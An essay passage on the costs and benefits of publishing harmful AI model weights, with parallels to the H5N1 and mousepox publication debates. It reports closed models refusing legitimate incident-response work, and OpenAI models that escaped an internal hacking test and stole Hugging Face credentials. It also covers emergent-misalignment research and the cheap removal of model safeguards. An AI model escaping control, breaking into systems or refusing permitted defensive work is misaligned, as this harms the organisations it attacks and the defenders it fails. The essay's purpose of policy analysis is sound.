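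A provider can also change a model without retiring it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, on which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%. Chat products may also add hidden instructions, filters or a web search to the language model, so when the product's behaviour changes, an outsider cannot tell which part is responsible.

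Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat published work. They took 85 articles from two leading 2024 software engineering conferences. Of these articles, 69 used OpenAI's models, and only five of the 69 came with materials complete enough to run. The researchers could partly reproduce two of those five studies and could not reproduce the other three.

One study that Angermeir's team could not reproduce measured how well models translate programs from one language to another. The original team reported that GPT-4 successfully translated 79.9% of Python programs. In 15 attempts, Angermeir's team never got an average above 56%. The original team did not specify which version of GPT-4 they used, so the model might have changed, but differences in the surrounding software or a mistake in the original work could also explain the gap. With a fixed file of weights, Angermeir's team could have ruled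 out a change in the model.

These results are weaker evidence for open weights than they first appear. Of the 85 articles, 35 came without code or data and another 15 had materials too incomplete to use. Retired models were an obstacle in at least four of the 18 studies that had looked promising, but missing files and unspecified software versions caused more trouble. The researchers could have made their work much easier to check without any company publishing a model. Studies that use hosted models can sometimes be checked too. Angermeir's team tested 32 of the original scores from a study of software that sorts computer logs, and 25 fell within the range the team got from 30 repeats.

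### What open weights leave out

Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep that exact version indefinitely. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend that researchers prefer open-weight models for work that must stay reproducible for a long time, and store the weights in a permanent archive with the paper. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) more modestly proposes that people who need a closed model run the same experiment on at least one open model as well. Part of the study can then still be reproduced if the provider withdraws the closed model.

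But the weights do not reveal what the model was trained on. If the training data included the test questions, a high score may reflect memorization more than ability, and nobody can rule this out without seeing the data. Retraining the model also requires the data, and none of the open releases in Mozilla's survey supplied enough information about it.

A harmful model's unreleased data may matter more for reproducibility than its weights. Researchers can use the weights to study how the finished model produces hateful text, but to learn how it came to do so, they may need the training data and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as model families whose developers publish all of these. A developer who cites reproducibility but publishes only the weights of a hateful chatbot leaves out much of what a scientist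 would want to reproduce.

Large models are also expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the chips needed to run a compressed form of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights would cost at least $200,000. The original form needs chips worth about $300,000, and a strict rerun should use it because compression can change a model's behaviour. Researchers can rent the hardware for less, and the small chatbots of 2020 need far less of it. Still, publishing a very large model's weights enables mainly people with money to check them.

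### What a redacted methods section takes away

Biologists had already argued over how much detail a reader needs. After the mousepox and poliovirus papers, some critics wanted journals to trim the methods sections of hazardous work. Satyanarayana describes how researchers and editors refused because they thought this would go against the principles of scholarly communication. In 2003 a group of editors and scientists published a joint statement in Science, Nature and other journals. They wrote that papers must contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work, and that independent verification was essential to scientific progress, including progress in national security. But they also wrote that editors should consider changing or refusing a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefits.

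The NSABB's first recommendation, to redact the H5N1 papers, was one such exception. The board wanted to stop replication "by those who would seek to do harm", according to an NIH statement quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (2014). But a printed methods section is as useful to those people as it is to other readers. The editors of 2003 had asked for papers that enabled replication, whereas Osterholm later objected to publishing the revised H5N1 papers, calling them "immediately and directly enabling" of replication, as *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports.

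A scientist who reads a redacted paper can still try to get the same result another way. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams had used different methods, so their results supported each other even without the details. A failed attempt is harder to interpret. *Dangerous for ferrets* (Doherty and Thomas, 2012) mentions that other groups had apparently tried and failed to produce similar viruses. Without the methods, such a group could not tell whether the published result was wrong or whether they had done something differently.

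Two papers on a new botulinum toxin show what can happen when scientists withhold details. The researchers reported in 2013 that existing antitoxins did not work against the toxin, and with the journal's agreement they kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. Lewis and colleagues point out that this severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterial strain, they found that the toxin was less different from known types than the first team had thought, and that existing antitoxins did neutralise it. Until then, health officials had no reliable assessment of the danger. The original alarm did have some basis, since *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* (2018) reports that antitoxins were between 20 and more than 500 times less efficient against this toxin than against the standard ones.

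Exact repeats of disputed experiments seem to be uncommon, though it is hard to say how often they happen. Scientists are more likely to build on the work. For example, Mark Buller's team at St. Louis University altered mousepox in much the same way as the Australians had and confirmed that the virus could defeat a vaccine. CIDRAP News' *Scientists research antidotes to super mousepox virus* (2003) reported that the team also found two combinations of treatments that protected the mice. The confirmation was useful, but it meant that a second laboratory had made the virus.

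### Whether a few checkers are enough

The laboratories that corrected the botulinum findings received the strain from suppliers who knew who was getting it, so they did not need the sequence to be public. If the same is true of models, reproducibility is a reason to give the weights to qualified checkers, but little reason to give them to everyone else.

*Robustness of the Ferret Model for Influenza Risk Assessment Studies* (Belser, Lau and colleagues, 2022) gives a rare estimate of how many laboratories it takes to check one kind of experiment. Eleven laboratories received the same two flu viruses and tested whether each could spread through the air between ferrets, using four pairs of animals per virus. The 2009 pandemic virus infected 35 of the 44 exposed ferrets, and every laboratory saw it spread. A bird virus infected only 6 of 43. Seven laboratories saw no spread of the bird virus,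 but one saw it infect three ferrets out of four, a result that would have been badly misleading on its own. The team calculated that three laboratories in agreement would give high confidence that a virus spreads well, and that five in agreement would give high confidence that it spreads poorly.

These numbers do not carry over directly to chatbots. A laboratory with four pairs of ferrets can get a misleading result by chance, whereas someone testing a model can run it thousands of times. When people checking a chatbot disagree, the more likely reason is that they used different tools. The tests on DialoGPT showed that a word list and a classifier can give very different rates for the same replies. Five teams using the same classifier would agree, but they would share its mistakes. A developer would therefore need checkers who use different methods, but far fewer of them than the number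 of people who downloaded GPT-4chan.

### Who would choose the checkers

A small group may miss things that a larger public would find. The ACM gives a badge to papers whose materials its reviewers consider complete and reusable. When Angermeir and colleagues examined the papers with this badge about a year later, half no longer met the requirements or never had. Some of the materials may have worked at the time of review, but reviewers who check only at publication cannot notice later failures.

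A developer that decides who gets the weights can also avoid its critics, so the checkers it chooses may be too friendly. Kilcher, for example, might not have picked Kathryn Cramer, who had publicly challenged him. Even well-meant cooperation can be a problem. Angermeir's team chose not to ask the original researchers for help because it might have biased the results, but anyone who has to apply to a developer for its model has already lost some of that independence. The ferret study had a similar weakness, since Fouchier and Kawaoka were among its authors. Belser and colleagues sensibly removed the laboratories' names from the data and gave the analysis to an independent statistician.

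The people a chatbot insults may not be among those who check its results. Dinan and colleagues cite surveys in which white men rated the same risks as less serious than women and non-white men did, and they warn developers to pay attention to who provides the estimates. This matters a great deal for offensive language, because offensiveness depends partly on how people take it. A panel of machine learning researchers could perfectly reproduce a model's rate of offensive replies and still be wrong about what is offensive.

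These are good reasons to let someone other than the developer choose the checkers, and to include people from the groups the model is likely to target, but they are weaker reasons for a public download. Most people targeted by online abuse have no use for the weights, and can judge a chatbot's replies from a transcript or a supervised demonstration. Studying a model's internal calculations does not always require a download either. Michaelov and colleagues describe a US research service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, that gives researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models on its own computers.

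Choosing checkers means reading applications, and a developer might reasonably decide that doing this for a small, occasionally rude chatbot would prevent too little harm to be worth the effort.

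## The argument from scientific benefit

People who defend a release often say that it is worth the risk because others will learn something new from it or use it to build defences. This argument holds only if the benefit is real and researchers could not have got it through narrower access, such as a gated download or a hosted model.

Both points are difficult to judge in advance. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), who each served on the NSABB for nine years, write in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* that nobody can measure the value of research in real time. Enough time has now passed to check what came of the 2012 bird flu papers.

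### How flu surveillance used the H5N1 mutations

The NSABB majority gave better surveillance as one reason for publishing the mutations, but called this a potential benefit that scientists still needed to validate. Francis Collins (2012), the NIH's director, sounded surer in his statement accepting the advice, writing that the information had "clear value" for public health preparedness.

The best-documented use of the mutations came a year later in Cambodia. Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues, many of whom worked in the WHO's flu surveillance network, explain in *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* (2014) how the network chooses strains for vaccines. Twice a year its experts compare viruses from infected people and animals with the candidate vaccine viruses they already have. Making a new candidate takes a lot of laboratory work, and H5N1 keeps changing, so they cannot prepare one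 for every variant. They therefore give priority to viruses with mutations that experiments have linked to infection in mammals.

Cambodia had 26 human cases of H5N1 in 2013, after 11 between 2005 and 2012 by the network's count. Viruses from the patients carried several of the mutations on the experts' list. The experts picked a virus with two of the mutations Kawaoka's team had linked to spread between ferrets, and moved it ahead of vaccine candidates from other branches of the H5N1 family. They already had reasons to want a new Cambodian candidate, because cases were rising and the viruses had drifted away from the existing candidates. But according to Schultz-Cherry and colleagues, nobody would have had reason to design a vaccine against that strain without the gain-of-function data.

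This benefit is real but modest. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, point out that manufacturers need at least three to six months to supply a matched vaccine, so the vaccine could not have affected the peak of the outbreak. The quick response may have saved a month or more. Investigators later found that the virus had not spread between people, and that the mutations had arisen after people were infected, not in poultry, so testing chickens would have given no warning. Earlier work also deserves some of the credit, since scientists had already linked many of the mutations to human infection before the two ferret papers.

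Experts still disagreed about the value of the findings more than a decade later. In Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024), an NIH spokesperson says scientists know from such projects which mutations are a greater threat to humans. Troy Sutton, a flu researcher at Pennsylvania State University, thinks the individual mutations matter less than what they do to the virus. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams found different mutations, but the relevant ones were in the same surface protein. Researchers now check that protein whenever a new H5N1 virus appears. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, says the research gave no new information that anyone could have used to develop countermeasures for humans. The Cambodian vaccine candidate seems to contradict him, although nobody has yet needed it to stop a pandemic.

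The outbreak in US dairy cattle, which officials confirmed in March 2024, was a harder test. By December the virus had infected more than 60 people in the United States, most of them farm workers. In April 2024 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that the virus from a patient in Texas had kept most of the genetic features of a bird virus but had one change known to help flu adapt to mammals. Officials could make this assessment quickly because they had a catalogue of worrying mutations. The ferret papers had added to the catalogue, but scientists had known about this change for years before 2012.

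The catalogue did not help detect the outbreak itself. Vets noticed that cows were ill and giving less milk, and by then the virus had probably been spreading among cattle for months. The NSABB minority had predicted something close to this when it said that surveillance was too weak to catch a dangerous virus early.

### What a safer method might have given

Lipsitch had made a more detailed version of his case ten years earlier in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014), which examined how quickly the world was sequencing bird flu viruses. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported over 1,580 outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu, nearly all of it H5N1, involving more than five million birds. A major public database received about 1,400 complete or partial H5N1 sequences from birds in those years, and most were more than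 eight months old when they became available. A list of dangerous mutations is of little use with delays that long.

They also doubted that officials would act on a warning. Another bird flu, H7N9, had already infected people and could spread through the air between ferrets without being modified in a laboratory. This was much stronger evidence of danger than a match with a list of mutations, yet most of China's live bird markets stayed open.

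A mutation's effect also depends on the rest of the virus's genes. When other researchers put the published mutations into more recent H5N1 viruses, the expected change did not appear. Checking viruses for the published mutations may therefore produce false alarms and miss dangerous strains.

Lipsitch and Galvani wanted scientists to study single flu proteins, use viruses that cannot reproduce, and compare the genes of viruses from birds and people. These methods are safer and usually cheaper, so a laboratory can test many more variants. They accepted that some questions require a whole virus, and for those they suggested seasonal flu strains, because most people have some immunity to them. They also thought a vaccine against all flu strains would be more useful than a stockpile of vaccines based on guesses about which strains will emerge.

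*A single mutation in bovine influenza H5N1 hemagglutinin switches specificity to human receptors* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used one of the safer methods during the cattle outbreak. It tested the surface protein alone, without making an infectious virus, and found that the cattle virus was closer than expected to being able to attach to human cells. The experiment could not show whether such a virus would spread through the air, which was the question Fouchier and Kawaoka had answered with ferrets.

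Whether the safer methods are good enough depends on their purpose. US funding rules asked whether a safer experiment could answer the same scientific question. *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (Evans, 2018) objects that this test overlooks different experiments that would promote the same values. For example, only a transmission experiment can show that a virus transmits, but if the purpose is to save lives in a pandemic, research on making vaccines faster might do more. Defenders of a release can make their case look stronger than it is by defining the benefit so narrowly that nothing else could supply it.

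These are mainly objections to doing the experiments. With the work already done, the NSABB had to decide how much publishing the details would add. The redacted papers it first recommended would still have revealed the biggest discovery, that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals at all.

The list of mutations was useful mainly to people who analyse flu viruses, most of whom were easy to identify. In 2014 the WHO's network had six collaborating centres, 13 reference laboratories for H5 viruses, and 141 national centres in 111 countries. The experts who chose the Cambodian strain could have done so with a private copy. Narrower access could therefore have produced the best-documented benefit, but nobody had built a system for it by March 2012, and a list sent to 141 national centres might not have stayed private for long.

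### Building a hate-speech detector without publishing a hateful model

Researchers had a similar choice when they wanted better hate speech detectors. Existing detectors relied heavily on slurs and swear words. They missed politely worded insults and flagged harmless sentences that mentioned a minority group. Correcting this required many examples of both kinds, which a language model can write much faster than people can.

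In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to generate about 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. They gave the model human-written examples and let it continue in the same style. For some statements, they also used a toxicity detector during generation to steer GPT-3 towards sentences the detector would get wrong. People who reviewed a sample labelled 94.5% of the toxic statements as hate speech and often could not tell that a machine had written them. Further training on the new data substantially improved detectors' performance on three sets of human-written text.

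The benefit was real, and it did not require publishing a hateful model. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, and the researchers used its hosted service, which gave them the probabilities they needed to steer the text. They then published the statements and the detectors trained on them, which other people could use without having a model that writes new abuse on demand.

The use of GPT-3 to generate training examples weakens the claim that GPT-4chan was valuable because it could generate them. A model trained on /pol/ might produce abuse that GPT-3 would not, and a detector might learn something from it, but GPT-4chan's developer could have published a large sample of its output instead of the weights. The work with GPT-3, however, relied on a company that allowed it. A provider that blocks hateful output would also block researchers who need it, unless it made an exception for them.

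### Models trained to misbehave for study

A better case for publishing harmful weights comes from research on how models become misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave alarming answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

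The researchers also trained a model on the same kind of code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model did not start to behave badly in general, so the apparent purpose of the code mattered as well as the code itself. The finding is useful to developers because it means a narrow fault in the training data can change a model's behaviour in areas nobody thought to test.

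Betley's team made the initial discovery on a closed model through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service, so hosted access was enough for that finding. They repeated it on open-weight models, where the effect was generally weaker, and published the weights of one of the altered models.

The effect was harder to explain from outside. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) presented simpler examples for other researchers to study. In biology, model organisms are species, such as fruit flies, that scientists study because they are easy to work with. The team fine-tuned small open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' replies to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and 99% were coherent, compared with 67% for the earlier open-weight model. The effect appeared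 even in a model with half a billion weights. The team published the fine-tuned models.

In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the same group examined the numbers passing between the layers of these models. They found a pattern associated with the bad behaviour in one model. Removing it from models trained on other kinds of bad advice made those models behave much better. These experiments required access to the models' internals, which a chat window does not provide.

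A company can do similar work on its own closed models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported finding patterns inside GPT-4o that controlled this misalignment. They also found that training an altered model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore its good behaviour. Outsiders can try that remedy on an open-weight model, but they cannot inspect GPT-4o to check the explanation.

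So this research required access to model weights, and outside researchers needed open ones. It is less clear that they needed the harmful versions. Anyone with the ordinary model and the training examples can cheaply make an altered copy, so the published copies mainly save time and ensure that everyone studies the same model. The risk of publishing them is also small. A model with half a billion weights that recommends bad investments offers little to a criminal who could download and fine-tune a much better one. The same reasoning would not justify releasing a powerful model that gives expert help with a virus, even if safety researchers would learn more from it.

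These projects do not show how much safety research depends on open weights. Counting the papers that used an open-weight model would overstate this dependence, because some researchers could have used a hosted model but chose an open one for its price or convenience.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an open-weight model helped Hugging Face, the company whose website had hosted GPT-4chan, investigate a real attack on its systems. An AI agent had entered through a malicious dataset, stolen passwords and other credentials, and moved through several groups of the company's computers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI both to notice the break-in and to investigate it. AI agents used the attacker's log of more than 17,000 actions to reconstruct the sequence, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from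 decoys in hours rather than the usual days.

The investigators first tried leading closed models through their providers' services. They had to submit large amounts of the attacker's commands and malicious code, and the safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

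Hugging Face estimated the time saved itself, but there is little reason to doubt that the model helped. It also helped in an emergency, when the company could not wait for a provider to change its safeguards. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack.

It is less clear whether narrower access would have worked as well. OpenAI (2026) gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted security workers, but only after the attack. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has a tier for defenders that covers incident response and malware analysis. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. That is a long wait during an attack like this one, which lasted from 9 to 13 July, but a security team could apply in advance. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work, and participants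 generally have to let it retain their data. A downloaded model has neither drawback, although the user needs the hardware to run it.

The case provides little evidence about how dangerous open-weight models are in an attacker's hands. Hugging Face did not at first know what kind of model had attacked it. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models, including one it had never released. They had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced their refusals. A ban on open weights would not have prevented the attack, but it might have slowed the investigation.

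The case also does not support publishing every harmful model. GLM-5.2 was useful because it was highly capable and would process malicious code. A chatbot trained to produce insults would not have helped. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because it hosts them, but it did not overstate the implications, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

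## The argument from misuse

The usual argument against publishing a harmful model's weights is that someone will use them to hurt people. Defenders of a release rarely deny this, but reply, as Kilcher did, that the same people could do the harm with a search engine, an older model or one that another developer will soon publish. The disagreement is therefore about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could do without it.

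Suppose fraudsters steal $50 million a year in one country, and would steal $52 million if a developer published a model that writes convincing messages. The release would add $2 million of harm a year, even if the fraudsters used the model for every message they sent. Counting the crimes that involve a model can therefore greatly overstate the harm its release adds.

### Attackers and defenders

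Shevlane and Dafoe propose a way to judge whether a publication will help attackers more than defenders. They assess the benefit to attackers by asking whether attackers could get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other, and whether they could use it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and further expertise.

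The people who gain most from a release are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a release. A scientific insight helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, while weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. For GPT-4chan, the zone included people who could run a model on a server but did not know how to fine-tune one. A government's propaganda agency would have gained very little, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by its effect on the most capable attackers.

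How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already know about the danger, how many of them will work on a remedy, whether a remedy exists, and how hard it is to get people to adopt it. A large technology company may employ enough AI researchers to discover the danger itself, in which case it learns little from publication.

Disclosing a software flaw often does well by these criteria. Attackers might have found the flaw anyway, since finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. The software's maker also learns from the disclosure what to fix in its next update. If the maker is told first, the flaw may be nearly useless to attackers by the time they learn of it.

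Other security flaws are much harder to correct. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed that someone with the key to one door in a large building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand and stop using a master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the custom of his own field, but locksmiths had no way to distribute a fix to every building.

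Viruses without a vaccine and AI misuse that exploits social habits are, like flaws in physical locks, harder to counter than software flaws. Even a good detector of fake voices would be hard to use against telephone fraud, because someone would have to monitor ordinary calls and deal with the false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only security, so a publication that fails their test might still be worthwhile for other reasons.

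Publishing a model that is good at hacking is unlike disclosing a software flaw, even though the flaws it targets can be corrected. A disclosure tells one maker exactly what is wrong, whereas the model is a tool for finding flaws in anybody's software. Each maker has to run the model and correct its own mistakes before an attacker finds them.

### A test for marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea of marginal risk into a six-step test. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes how much of this harm already happens and how people defend against it. The remaining steps are to look for evidence that open models add to the harm, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

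Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk to society, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

They then worked through two cases. Hackers already had automated tools for finding software flaws, and in early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that any had succeeded in automating the task with an open model, so they judged the marginal risk low. Fake sexual images of real people also predated open models. People had made them with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used an older technique to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues still judged the marginal risk of this old harm considerable, because someone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person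 and pass it on to others who had no skill.

The result depends on what the release is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues accept several comparisons, including one with a closed model, and note that closed models' safeguards also fail. Comparing each release only with the previous one can hide a large cumulative change. Suppose ten developers in turn publish a model that enables 5% more fraud than the one before. Each developer can call its own contribution small, but the tenth model enables 63% more fraud than the model that preceded the first.

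Kapoor and colleagues say their test cannot determine whether a model should be released, because it offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits. It also cannot cover harms nobody has thought of.

### When someone else will publish anyway

Developers who predict that someone else will publish an equivalent model are sometimes right, as the students who rebuilt GPT-2 showed. But the later model does not undo the harm done in the meantime.

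The following numbers are invented. Suppose a certain model would let criminals carry out 200 serious break-ins a month that they otherwise could not. Another developer will publish an equivalent model in six months. Defenders need six months with either model to fix enough flaws to halve the number of break-ins.

| Developer's decision | Break-ins in months 1–6 | Break-ins in months 7–12 | Total |
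|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Publish now | 1,200 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Withhold from everyone | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Withhold, but give defenders access | 0 | 600 | 600 |

After a year, criminals carry out 100 break-ins a month in all three cases. By then, publishing six months early has added 600 break-ins compared with complete secrecy and 1,200 compared with giving defenders private access. The claim that someone else will publish is true in this example, yet the early release still does considerable harm. The example leaves out honest users, who would have gained six months of use.

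Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the prediction that others will publish anyway and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each publishes because it expects the others to. Each can truthfully say that its own release made almost no difference, although together they caused all the harm. A shared rule against publishing would have prevented it.

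The weakness of this reply is that a single company can't choose the rule for its rivals. If the other four are certain to publish, the fifth loses customers by holding back and prevents no harm. But a company is rarely certain of its rivals' plans, and its own release may persuade a hesitant rival to publish. Citing a rival's plans is a poor excuse if the company can't say who will publish, when, and how similar the model will be.

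Hedlin applies the argument to countries. He writes that if the United States prohibited open-weight models, it would cede the field to China, and people everywhere would download more dangerous Chinese models instead. This is a reasonable objection to a national ban but a much weaker defence of releasing a dangerous American model, because Hedlin wants the government to pay developers for open models that meet safety criteria. He also thinks the two countries could agree on common standards more easily if both had such models, which would bring them closer to the field-wide rule Shevlane and Dafoe have in mind.

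### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg identified a related problem they named the unilateralist's curse. When any of several groups can take a step alone, the group with the most optimistic estimate of the step's effects decides for everyone.

Suppose ten groups each have a model whose release would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so even if no group is reckless, the chance that at least one releases its model is about 65%. With twenty groups it is about 88%.

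The mistakes may not be independent. If all ten groups rely on the same faulty test, the chance of a wrong release is closer to 10%, although all of them may then publish. The groups could agree to publish only if at least five of them think release is safe. With independent mistakes, this would reduce the chance of a wrong release to about 0.2%. If every group had a veto instead, ten groups that each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting would block a good release 65% of the time.

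Biologists face the same problem when an author takes a rejected manuscript from journal to journal until one accepts it. With weights, the problem gets worse after release, because everyone with a copy can decide to share it. If each of the 1,400 downloads of GPT-4chan had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a repost, the chance of at least one repost would have been about 75%.

### Whether models help amateurs with biology

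Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) ran an early and much-cited experiment on open weights and biological weapons, reported in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access…?* They asked 17 people from the Boston area to pretend to be terrorists who wanted the 1918 influenza virus. The participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's own chat version. Outsiders had fine-tuned the other to remove its refusals, and the researchers then trained it further on virology papers.

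Meta's version refused nearly every openly malicious request, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. The alteration cost about $200, compared with an estimated $5 million to train the original. The additional training on virology papers did not noticeably improve the answers. No participant obtained all the information the researchers considered necessary in one to three hours, though one came close.

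The experiment showed convincingly that safeguards on open weights were cheap to remove. It could not show how much the altered model helped, because participants also searched the web and no group worked with web search alone. Gopal and colleagues replied that they had never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argued that a model makes it quicker to find and easier to understand, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks feasible. This is plausible, but they could have measured the effect with a comparison group.

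Two studies in 2024 compared people using a language model with people using only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues report that neither study found a significant increase in access to the information needed for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

A later trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested laboratory work rather than planning. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with only the internet on tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. About 5% of the group with models completed the core tasks, against about 7% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and today's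 models are considerably more capable than those of mid-2025.

Tests of the models themselves are more worrying. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay, points out that several 2025 models outperformed expert virologists on a test of practical virology questions. Its author estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, but calls this estimate very uncertain. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people. The essay puts that added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. Multiplying 30 million by 0.1% gives only 30,000 deaths, so reaching 100,000 would require a chance of about 0.3% or some much deadlier pandemics.

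The essay still concludes that the benefits of releasing such models probably outweigh these deaths. Its author thinks there is roughly a 30% chance that AI systems will eventually take control from humans, and expects open weights to reduce that risk by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. Someone who considers a takeover unlikely would reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimate of deaths. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, which are less dangerous. The author agreed that the benefit was uncertain and did not recommend campaigning for such releases.

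### Recorded uses of altered models

People remove models' safeguards often and quickly. Gopal and colleagues found that a version of a smaller Llama 2 model without its safeguards appeared within two days of Meta's release. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, examined more than 8,600 online repositories of models altered to remove safeguards. In tests, unaltered models complied with about 19% of unsafe requests and altered ones with about 80%. Many repositories hold copies or compressed forms of the same model, so there are fewer distinct models than repositories. The total also doesn't measure what users did with the models, and some people use them only because they dislike being refused.

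Criminals have advertised such models since at least 2023, when the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot for sale on a hacking forum. Its seller said it was based on GPT-J, the model Kilcher had fine-tuned. The advertisement shows that the seller expected demand, but not that WormGPT let buyers commit crimes they could not have committed otherwise.

The best-known case involving propaganda is a Russian network of fake news websites that the security company Recorded Future calls CopyCop. In 2025 the company reported that the network was running altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. The network could already write propaganda with OpenAI's models, but running open weights itself meant that no provider could close its account.

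The evidence of harm is clearest for sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues cite several cases of people using open image models to make fake sexual pictures of real victims. They also warn that machine-made images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police who investigate such material. These cases involve image generators rather than conversational models, but they show that open weights can do serious harm when a user needs only the model and a victim's photograph.

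Open models so far seem to help mainly skilled hackers. The security publication Lawfare reports that these models speed up experts' work but cannot run a complete attack campaign on request. It also describes a hacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. A fair estimate of marginal risk has to account for the misuse that closed models' safeguards already fail to stop.

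### How far open models lag in hacking

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long open models take to gain abilities found only in closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

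AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One required 32 steps to attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It had less confidence in the longer tests because it had fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

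Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but usually complied when the testers tried again. It was also cheap to run. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April 2026 that had shown an unusually large jump in hacking ability. Anthropic considered that model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected defenders.

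### GLM-5.3

Within about five months, an open model was nearly as good at hacking. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. It then published them for anyone to download.

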